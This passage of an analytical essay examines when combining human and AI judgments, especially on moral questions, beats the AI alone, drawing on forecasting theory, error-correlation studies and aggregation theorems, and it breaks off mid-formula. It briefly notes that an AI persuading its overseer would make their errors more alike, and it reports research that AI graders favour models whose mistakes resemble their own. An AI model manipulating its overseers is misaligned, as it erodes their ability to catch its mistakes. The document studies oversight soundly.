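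Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* why this can make sense. When two forecasts have highly correlated errors, they tend to be too high together or too low together, and the less accurate one tends to miss by more. If the human's forecast is higher than the AI's, the most likely explanation is that both are too high and hers is off by more. The gap between them then indicates how far to correct the AI's forecast, and in which direction.

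People are unlikely to accept such a rule for moral decisions, because an overseer who argued for more compensation would reduce it. Once she understood the rule, she could raise the award by naming a low figure, and the earlier correlation between her errors and the AI's would then no longer hold.

The rule is also sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. Giving the human a weight of −0.64 beats using the AI alone only if the true correlation is above 0.83. If it is really 0.6, the error variance rises to 1.71, compared with 1 for the AI alone. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since giving her a weight of 0.23 when the true correlation is 0.9 produces an error variance of only 1.19. Radchenko and colleagues find more generally that where negative weights are optimal, small errors in the estimated inputs can change the weights a great deal. For example, suppose the correlation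 is 0.95 and the AI's typical error is 1. The human's best weight is 0.5 if her typical error is also 1, −0.38 if it is 1.1, and 1.45 if it is 0.9.

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero, which Radchenko and colleagues call trimming. Trimming helps by making the estimated weights less erratic, but they argue that zero is an arbitrary cutoff and that a tuned one does better. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which has a long record of past errors for tuning the cutoff, their tuned cutoff improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. For a human and an AI judging moral questions, a cutoff of zero seems the sensible choice, and it means following the AI alone whenever the correlation looks high.

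### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

In practice, simple averages often do at least as well as the theoretically best weights, because estimating those weights from past cases introduces error. If the judges' errors are normally distributed, estimating the weight from T past cases adds v/(T − 2) to the error variance on average, where v is the variance under the perfect weight.

Suppose two judges are nearly equal, with typical errors of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. The best possible weights give an error variance of 0.870, and equal weights give 0.883. The difference is so small that estimating the weights takes more than 70 past cases with known answers to beat equal weights on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that forecasts events, reports a similar result from combining ten runs of the system. A plain average,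 a median and a trimmed average scored within 0.0004 of each other, and all were clearly better than a single run.

The advice to use equal weights suits panels of similar judges, but not one human paired with a much more accurate AI. If the AI's typical error is 1, the human's is 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a plain average has an error variance of 1.04, slightly worse than the AI alone. At that correlation, averaging helps only if the human's typical error is less than 1.46 times the AI's. Estimating the weight from 8 past cases would also do slightly worse than the AI alone, but with 20 cases the error variance falls to 0.92, which keeps more than half of the possible gain. The options for such a pair are to follow the AI alone or to find enough cases with accepted answers to estimate a modest weight for the human.

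### What more humans are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, give a simple measure of what a panel loses when its members err together. Suppose n equally good judges have errors with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judges, k of them, would have s²/k. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

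k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. As n grows, k approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the value of an additional correlated expert as usually very little. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* adds that agreement among experts differs a good deal between fields, so the limit is much tighter in some than in others.

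A human panel can be worth including even when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose the AI's typical error is still 1, each human's is 1.5, and the correlation between any human's error and the AI's is 0.3, but the humans' errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Adding one human to the AI lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.87. Five humans lower it to 0.79 and an unlimited number would lower it to 0.75, so the first human provides just over half of the possible reduction. The panel on its own would always be less accurate than the AI, because its error variance can't fall below 1.13.

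### The image-classification study

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding theory for judges who choose among labels and state their confidence. In its model, each judge forms a score for every label. The true label's score is higher on average by an amount a, which measures how well the judge can tell labels apart. The noise in the two judges' scores has a correlation ρ. The machine's scores are visible for all the labels, but the human reports only a choice and a confidence of low, medium or high, so the model infers her scores from those.

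The accuracy of the combined pair then rises with a single quantity R, where σ is the size of the noise:

R² = (aH² + aM² − 2ρ·aH·aM) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

This is the Bates–Granger result in another form. If each judge's typical error is s = σ/a, then R² is one divided by the smallest achievable error variance. In both forms, raising the correlation ρ lowers the pair's accuracy only until ρ reaches the ratio of the weaker judge's signal to the stronger one's, where the weaker judge adds nothing.

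Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" more narrowly than this section does, to mean that a human-machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Their fitted correlations were about 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between machines. Under the formulas with those values, a mixed pair wins when the human's signal is between about 0.72 and 1.27 times the machine's. If human and machine were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 0.41 and 2.06. Outside the range, adding a second judge of the stronger kind is better than adding one of the weaker kind.

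One study tested this with 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels of noise. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications, and five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. Mixed pairs did well when the two partners were about equally accurate, and they won only within a narrow range of accuracy differences, as the theory predicts. On the least distorted images, pairs scored 89.5% using only the verdicts and 92.7% when they also used both partners' confidence. On the most distorted images, the scores were 63.6% and 72.2%. The machine's confidence improved accuracy more than twice as much as the human's, probably because the machine scored all 16 labels and the human rated only her own choice.

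Steyvers and colleagues concluded that human judgment can stay useful in a domain after an AI becomes more accurate than people. But the networks they used, such as AlexNet and VGG-19, were often close to human accuracy on these distorted images, so the study is best read as evidence about judges of similar accuracy and tells us little about an AI that is far more accurate.

### How well the AI knows when it is wrong

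The human can correct a stronger AI only if someone knows which of its answers to doubt. Li and Steyvers (2025) distinguish two properties of stated confidence. Calibration is how well the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and a simple adjustment afterwards can often fix it. Sensitivity is whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and it is much harder to improve. They measure sensitivity by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

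In *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), 110 people watched a three-second animation of colored dots and named the most common color. They stated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise. Before seeing the AI's answer, they were right about 55% of the time.

| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
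| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence was a good guide to when it was right, helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was a poorer guide. When confidence was uninformative, the human and AI together did barely better than the AI alone.

Li and Steyvers also give a formula for the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI when its confidence is high enough and otherwise relies on the human. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the human is right 80% of the time on every question, and their errors are independent. The decision-maker's accuracy is then 90% when the AUC of the AI's confidence is 0.5, 91.3% at 0.76, 93.6% at 0.89 and 96.8% at 0.99. Because the human is the same in all four cases, the differences come from how well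 the AI's confidence identifies its own errors.

Participants in the experiment learned the correct answer after every trial, so over 100 trials they could find out how far to trust the AI's confidence. People who use an AI's moral judgments would rarely get that feedback, so the gains would probably be smaller for them.

### Human and AI forecasters

Forecasting is the best place to check whether adding human judgment still improves on a strong AI, because the questions eventually have known answers and forecasters state probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

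*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared its AI system with prediction-market prices, which pool the bets of many traders. On one set of questions, the AI scored 0.085 without seeing the market price, and the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). Seeing the less accurate market price improved the AI's score by about 12%, to 0.075.

The same report then fitted a weighted average of the AI's forecast and the price. The price got a weight of only 0.14, and on held-out questions the mixture scored 0.079, worse than the AI's 0.075. The version of the AI that scored 0.075 had already been given the price, so the test seems to show only that counting the price a second time doesn't help, though the report concludes that the price adds no signal to the AI on these questions. On a second set of questions, from more heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, scoring 0.111 to the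 AI's 0.126. A mixture that gave the AI a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested plain averaging in a case where the AI was far more accurate. Language models and people ranked 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true one, and the best of three experts with business training reached 0.45. Combining these two rankings gave 0.67, and combining those of every model and person also did worse than the best model alone.

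The paper calls this an "augmentation trap," in which adding human judgment to a stronger machine brings back noise. The published figures allow a rough check on whether better weights would have helped. An equal mix of the machine's ranking (0.74) and the expert's (0.45) scored 0.67, which implies that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. The expert's best weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.61 (0.45/0.74), so even the best weights would have gained almost nothing from her ranking. With only 30 projects and one expert, though, this is weak evidence about human forecasters in general.

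A second AI may be a better partner than a person. In the Kickstarter study, the best model combined with another strong model reached 0.77, though the gain was too small to be statistically significant. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to divide five forecasts among five models was to take two from one model, one from each of three others and none from the fifth. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest. It also reports that AI assistance makes human forecasters more accurate, but that doesn't show whether humans make the AI more accurate.

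The gap between human and AI forecasters has closed quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still beat every AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, cited in the same article, suggested that AI systems had drawn level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. These results don't show whether pooling the winning AI's forecasts with those of the best humans would have beaten the AI alone, because a tournament ranks its entrants separately.

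If the two are now about equally accurate, the Bates–Granger formula predicts that pooling them will help unless their errors are almost perfectly correlated. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives some reason to expect a substantial correlation. It lists the AI's remaining flaws as misapplied probability, overconfidence and missed connections, which it notes human forecasters share. It also says AI still has worse judgment than people about how things tend to go, but makes up for it with far more research.

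Humans may have more to add on questions about the effects of a choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The experts it consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Deciding whether an action is right often depends on a conditional forecast.

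## Do humans and AI make the same moral mistakes?

A less reliable human can improve on an AI only if she is right on some questions the AI gets wrong. How often the two agree doesn't show whether she is, because they agree when both are right and also, on yes-or-no questions, when both are wrong.

In the earlier pair, the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the human on 80. They are both right on 75 questions and both wrong on 5, so they agree on 80, and their phi is 0.25. Two judges who also agree on 80 questions but are each right on only 60 must both be right on 50 and both wrong on 30, which gives a phi of 0.58. On yes-or-no questions, the share where both are right minus the share where both are wrong always equals the sum of the two reliabilities minus one, so the agreement rate and the two reliabilities together determine phi. Anyone can observe the agreement rate, but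 measuring the reliabilities requires a standard of correctness.

A formula in Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, gives the stakes. If the AI errs with probability e and the human with probability f, both err with probability

ef + φ√(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f))

If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the human in 80%, both are wrong in 2% + φ × 12% of cases, where φ is the correlation between their errors. A perfect selector, which picks the right judgment whenever either makes it, is therefore right in (98 − 12φ)% of cases.

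Most research on AI moral judgment can't be used to estimate phi, because it treats people's average answer as correct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether the models match human judgments. Under that standard, a mistake the AI shares with the human majority counts as a correct answer.

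### Why errors might be shared

Language models first learn from an enormous body of human writing, during pretraining. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. If most of what people have written about a practice contains the same moral mistake, a model will probably repeat it. A model trained only on writing from a society that took slavery for granted and an overseer who grew up in that society would both be likely to approve of slavery.

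Developers then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it using human ratings and examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an extreme case called Delphi, a model that learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. Random slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, mostly average out over that many judgments, but mistakes that most of the raters make do not. This kind of training therefore passes on the errors that people have in common, and an overseer from the same population would probably make them too.

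Both judges may also work from the same misleading description. If a case file leaves out that a patient refused treatment last year, the human and the AI can reach the same wrong answer for that reason alone. Slanted descriptions can have a similar effect. *A moral Turing test* reports that GPT models' moral judgments shift with the framing of a scenario much as people's do, and that the shifts may be larger in GPT-3.5.

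Finally, people may copy the AI. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral question varied from one occasion to another but still influenced people's judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

Copying the AI's answers can make a human more accurate but less useful. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the human is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she adopts the AI's answer on a random half of the questions, her accuracy rises to 85%. But the share of questions that she alone gets right falls from 8% to 4%, and phi, the correlation between their errors, rises from 0 to 0.42. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would then score 94% instead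 of 98%. An AI that tried to persuade her would raise phi further. The remedy is to record her judgment before she sees the AI's.

### Why errors might differ

Models can be sensitive to details of wording that people would ignore. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affects models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models don't hold up.

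An AI error that depends on a label has little to do with what the human finds difficult, so it lowers the correlation between human and AI errors (phi). This gives the human something to correct, but it's a poor reason to keep her involved, because asking the AI each question in several wordings and taking the majority answer could remove much of the same noise.

An AI's lack of lived context is a reason to expect that a human judge has something to add. A nurse who has cared for a patient for a month may know that he says yes to everything when his daughter is in the room. An AI that reads only the case file lacks that information, and rewording the question would not supply it. Context also varies by culture. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that model judgments align well with people's in some languages and poorly in others.

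People also make mistakes that an AI may avoid, because they get tired and judge cases in which they have a stake. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, and found that the models' answers were more altruistic. Those answers weren't necessarily right, since advice can also demand too much of people. An AI that earns no money may still have learned to favor its developer's interests.

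Fatigue and self-interest make the human wrong where the AI is right. They may lower phi, but they don't help her correct the AI.

### Mistakes that models share with each other

Researchers have measured shared error most thoroughly between pairs of models, because models are tested on multiple-choice questions with answer keys. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards, with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one run by the company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Overall agreement would have been a misleading measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right.

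When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would coincide a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, errors coincided 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they were random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

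This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no moral questions. They have only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer, and the rate is always 100%.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions. The only standard was a set of human ratings, which they acknowledge are subjective, so this test is more like a moral one. Two models' deviations from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that could come from errors in the human ratings. If a rater underestimated a good candidate, every model that judged the candidate correctly would give a higher rating than the human did, and this would look like shared model error.

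Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same average accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than chance, a negative value means they agree less than chance, and the maximum is 1.

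In the 100-question example, the AI and human have an observed agreement of 0.80 and a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. CAPA is then 0.06/0.26, or 0.23, close to the phi of 0.25. The measures can differ more on questions with more than two options, because CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while phi counts only whether each judge was wrong. CAPA requires an answer key only for chance agreement, which depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct option.

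Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Average similarity rose with accuracy, including within individual subjects. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this rise. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, though Goel and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

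They also tested nine language models as graders of other models' answers. Every grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and this held after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy. A second AI checking the first may therefore approve errors it would have made itself.

Neither study measured how often models and people make the same mistakes, and the exam questions mostly tested knowledge and reasoning rather than moral judgment. Goel and colleagues mention earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If the same is true of moral judgment, human overseers would catch fewer of the mistakes that more capable models make, but the evidence from moral ratings is mixed.

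### Moral ratings from people and models

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's and GPT-3.5's average ratings of 464 moral scenarios, which ranged from yelling at a server to serious violence. The result encouraged the idea that language models could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments.

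A high correlation between human and AI ratings can hide large differences. If people rate three actions −1, 0 and 1 and an AI rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although the AI's judgments are three times as extreme. A study led by Matthew Grizzard compared two GPT models with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse.

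Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether the agreement holds when a scenario's meaning changes. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of Dillion's scenarios so that it described a very different action. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

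On the original scenarios, each model's ratings had a correlation of between 0.97 and 0.99 with the average human ratings. On the reworded scenarios, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording changed human ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments.

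| Original → reworded scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
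| Helping a man in a wheelchair *cross* → *into* a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

These ratings have no answer key, but for several scenarios hardly anyone would dispute the answer. The published average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini have the same sign for all 30 original scenarios and opposite signs for 8 of the reworded ones, including the first four rows of the table. Shaving a man is not an outrage, and freeing people who were rightly convicted is not admirable, so people were right in these cases and could have corrected the model's mistakes.

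In the last row, however, people and the AI may have made the same mistake. If "into a busy intersection" means leaving the man in traffic, both averages are on the wrong side of zero. People may have read the sentence too quickly and assumed that he was being helped across.

Schröder and colleagues wrote the rewordings to expose models that respond to familiar phrases, so eight in 30 is not an estimate of how often people can correct an AI. All four models are also much weaker than those of 2026, and newer ones may well take the changed words into account. But the study does show that near-perfect agreement on familiar scenarios does not predict agreement on slightly different ones.

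### Whether larger models judge more like people

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models a survey of 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated. Each description fits one category in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. For almost every developer, the larger, more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

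Kirgis calls the results preliminary. They rest on one human sample, and the evidence for the drift is a plot that compresses each model's ratings into two dimensions. He also can't tell which stage of training causes the drift.

If the drift is real, larger models are becoming less reliable, assuming "correct" means what Americans on average think. But if Americans overrate loyalty, the models may be correcting a human mistake. Either way, people and models would disagree more often, and Kirgis's data can't show which is right.

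By contrast, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and drinking alcohol. Many of the earlier or smaller models had near-zero or negative correlations with the survey averages, while advanced models fine-tuned to follow instructions had much higher correlations.

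The two results may be compatible, because Kirgis asked models how wrong an action is, while many of the prompts in the survey study asked what people in a given country believe about it. An AI could become better at predicting people's moral opinions while its own verdicts moved away from them, and only the verdicts bear on whether it makes the same mistakes as its overseers.

### Same verdict, different reasons

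Humans and AI can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about what supports it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. She either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five language models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated her moral character and her motives on six-point scales.

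The models ranked her character across the four versions largely as people did, and most of them also judged reporting more favorably than silence. But they explained her behavior differently than people did. The table shows how the average rating changes when she reports the fraud instead of staying silent, with human ratings taken from the smaller group of people.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
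|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

When the physician reported the fraud, people saw more duty and more hostility in her, but no greater wish to help. Every model rated her wish to help higher, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. People who saw more hostility judged her character less favorably, but this link was weaker or absent in four of the five models.

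Neither side is mistaken here, because the physician is fictional and has no real motives. Wu and Dreher also warn that each rater gave all the ratings together, so the study can't show that anyone worked out her motives first and then judged her character. It also covers only one story. But if the pattern is general, a human and an AI that agree in ordinary cases would disagree where malice matters, for example in deciding whether a complaint was an act of revenge. Their errors would differ in those cases, and someone looking only at past verdicts would not expect this.

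### A bias that people and models share

Cheung and colleagues come closest to identifying a shared moral error. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. They also ran a second, preregistered study with 490 people. In some of the dilemmas, serving the greater good meant breaking a moral rule.

People tend to judge harm they cause as worse than equal harm they allow, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had the same bias more strongly, usually endorsing inaction. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains why the bias is hard to isolate in standard dilemmas, where acting also saves the most lives. Someone who refuses to act may be following a moral rule or may simply prefer inaction.

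In the second study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no." Rephrasing a question so that "no" meant a different choice could change a model's decision, even though the physical action stayed the same. At least one of those two answers must be wrong, whatever the correct moral theory is. People didn't tend to answer "no," so they didn't share this error.

Omission bias is harder to classify. Many philosophers hold that doing harm really is worse than allowing it, and if they are right, some of the refusals are correct. But suppose the bias is a mistake, and a human wrongly refuses to act in 20 of 100 dilemmas, while an AI with a stronger version of the bias wrongly refuses in those 20 and 15 others. Phi is then 0.68. The AI is never right where the human is wrong, so the human should decide such questions alone, even if the AI is more reliable on moral questions in general.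 The 20 shared errors would remain, because both verdicts are wrong in those dilemmas.

### Direct measurements

None of these comparisons of people's and models' moral judgments scores both against an independent standard, so none gives a phi, the correlation between their errors. As the nearest substitute, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a phi of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models, on safety tasks with answer keys. About a quarter of those tasks concern values or fairness.

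To measure phi for moral questions, people and an AI would have to answer the same questions separately and be scored against an accepted key. This would not take many questions. The standard error of phi would be roughly 0.1 with 100 questions and 0.05 with 400. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, an error of 0.05 in phi changes the perfect selector's score by only 0.6 percentage points.

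Measuring phi, the correlation between human and AI errors, is difficult because it requires an answer key. The easiest way to build one is to keep only the questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to free people who were rightly convicted. Such a test can catch an AI that misreads a sentence, but it would score any mistake that nearly everyone makes as a correct answer. A test written by slaveholders, for example, would have marked approval of slavery as correct. Because shared mistakes would be missed, the measured phi would be too low, and the human would look like a better check on the AI than she is.

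## What can be guaranteed when the error correlation is unknown?

Nobody has yet measured how often people and AI make the same moral mistakes, so anyone who combines their judgments has to choose a rule without knowing the error correlation. A rule that looks sensible can then do badly, even if both judges honestly report how sure they are.

In the earlier example, the human stated 90% confidence and the AI 70% on 12 questions. Following her on those questions raised the expected score from 90 to 92.4, but only if her errors were spread evenly over her 60 confident answers. She is wrong on 6 of the 60, and all 6 could fall among the 12, on questions that the AI answers correctly. Following the more confident judge would then score 84. With the same stated confidences, it would score 96 if she were right on all 12 and the AI were wrong on 6 of them.

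### Calibrated judges with no joint record

A judge is calibrated if, among the questions where it gives "yes" a probability p, the answer is yes for a share p. A deterministic rule for combining judges always gives the same yes-or-no answer for the same stated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, even if every judge is calibrated, any such rule will be less accurate than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

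The proof constructs a bad situation for whatever rule someone proposes. Say the AI gives "yes" a 75% chance and the human gives it 20%. A plain average puts it at 47.5%, multiplying their odds puts it at 43%, and the human is the more confident of the two, so all three rules answer no. Now consider these 16 questions:

| Number of questions | True answer | AI's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | Answer under all three rules |
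|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 20% | No |
| 1 | No | 75% | 0% | No |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | No |

Both judges are calibrated. Out of 16 questions, the AI gives a 75% chance of yes on four, of which three are yes, and the human gives a 20% chance of yes on fifteen, of which three are yes. The AI gets 15 right, while the human and the rules each get 13. If we add 16 more questions with the judges' roles swapped, each judge gets 28 of the 32 right, but the rules get only 26.

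The same method gives a counterexample to any rule that sometimes overrules the AI and sometimes overrules the human. We take a pair of probabilities at which the rule overrules the AI and build a batch of questions on which doing so is a mistake. We then do the same for the human and combine the two batches.

Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each judge separately. The human's 20% is accurate across the fifteen questions where she states it, but on the three of those where the AI states 75%, the answer is always yes. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reports the related result that a combined forecast is not, in general, calibrated to what the human knows. It suggests training the AI's probabilities to take account of the human's judgments, which would require records of both judges on the same cases.

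The one exception is when a judge is certain. A calibrated judge who states exactly 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the other judge knows. One judge can therefore decide every case except those where the other is certain. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where officials sometimes leave line calls to a machine that is certain. In moral decisions, the AI could decide while the human corrects only obvious errors, such as the AI reading "shave" as "shame."

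A confidence of 95% isn't enough for the guarantee, and no real overseer is infallible. But her overrides can lower the score by at most the number of questions on which she is certain and wrong. If she claims certainty on 20 of the 100 questions and is wrong on one of them, the rule scores at least 89, compared with 90 for the AI alone.

The theorem shows that bad situations exist, but not that they are common. Peng and colleagues point out that they can be avoided if the judges' errors are independent, or if there is a record of how the judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no answers. On graded questions, a plain average never has a larger squared error than the worse judge. If the AI's typical error is 1 and the human's is 1.5, their average has a typical error of at most 1.25, which is smaller than the human's but not necessarily smaller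 than the AI's.

### Known records, unknown correlation

Overseers may know how accurate each judge is without having tested both on the same cases. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) analyze this situation in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, looking for the rule with the best worst-case payoff across every possible correlation. When there are two possible truths and two possible actions, that rule is to use the best source and ignore the others.

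Not knowing the error correlation weakens the case for a human veto. Suppose there are 100 proposed actions, half of them right, and a right action is worth 1 while a wrong one is worth −5. The AI alone (90% reliable) approves 45 right actions and 5 wrong ones, for a total of 20. If a human (80% reliable) has a veto and errs independently, 36 right actions and 1 wrong one go ahead, for a total of 31. But if she approves all 5 of the AI's wrong actions and her 10 mistaken objections are all to right actions the AI approved, 35 right actions and 5 wrong ones go ahead, for a total of 10.

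Someone who can't rule out the last case gets the best guarantee by following the AI, but a little evidence could change this. Even if all her mistaken objections are to cases the AI rightly approved, the veto beats the AI alone as long as she catches at least three of its five wrong approvals.

The result is different when a decision has separate parts. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, a health agency must decide whether to give patients a Covid treatment. It knows how cough and fever each relate to Covid and flu, but not how the two symptoms are correlated. Using cough alone guarantees a payoff of 8.5, and using fever alone guarantees 6.5. Suppose the agency must also decide on a flu treatment, for which fever guarantees 8.5 and cough 6.5. Basing both decisions on the same symptom guarantees a total of 15, while basing the Covid decision on cough and the flu decision on fever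 guarantees 17, whatever the correlation.

A human who is less reliable than the AI overall can therefore still be worth using if she is better at some part of the decision. If the AI is better at every part, the worst-case rule gives her judgment no weight. But that rule is cautious, and anyone with good reason to think the errors are roughly independent would give up a real gain by following it.

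### When an added judge is sure to help

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers a human who makes forecasts and could also use an AI's. She knows how good her own forecasts are and can easily see how the AI's vary with hers. She doesn't know how well the AI's forecasts track the truth, because outcomes are hard to observe. She assumes only that the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, which measures how strongly the two vary together, is at least δ.

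If the two judges' errors are not positively correlated, any δ above zero is enough. There is then a way of adding the AI's answer to her forecast, with a small weight, that reduces her expected squared error in every situation she considers possible. If the errors are positively correlated, such a guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × Var(H | truth) / Var(H)

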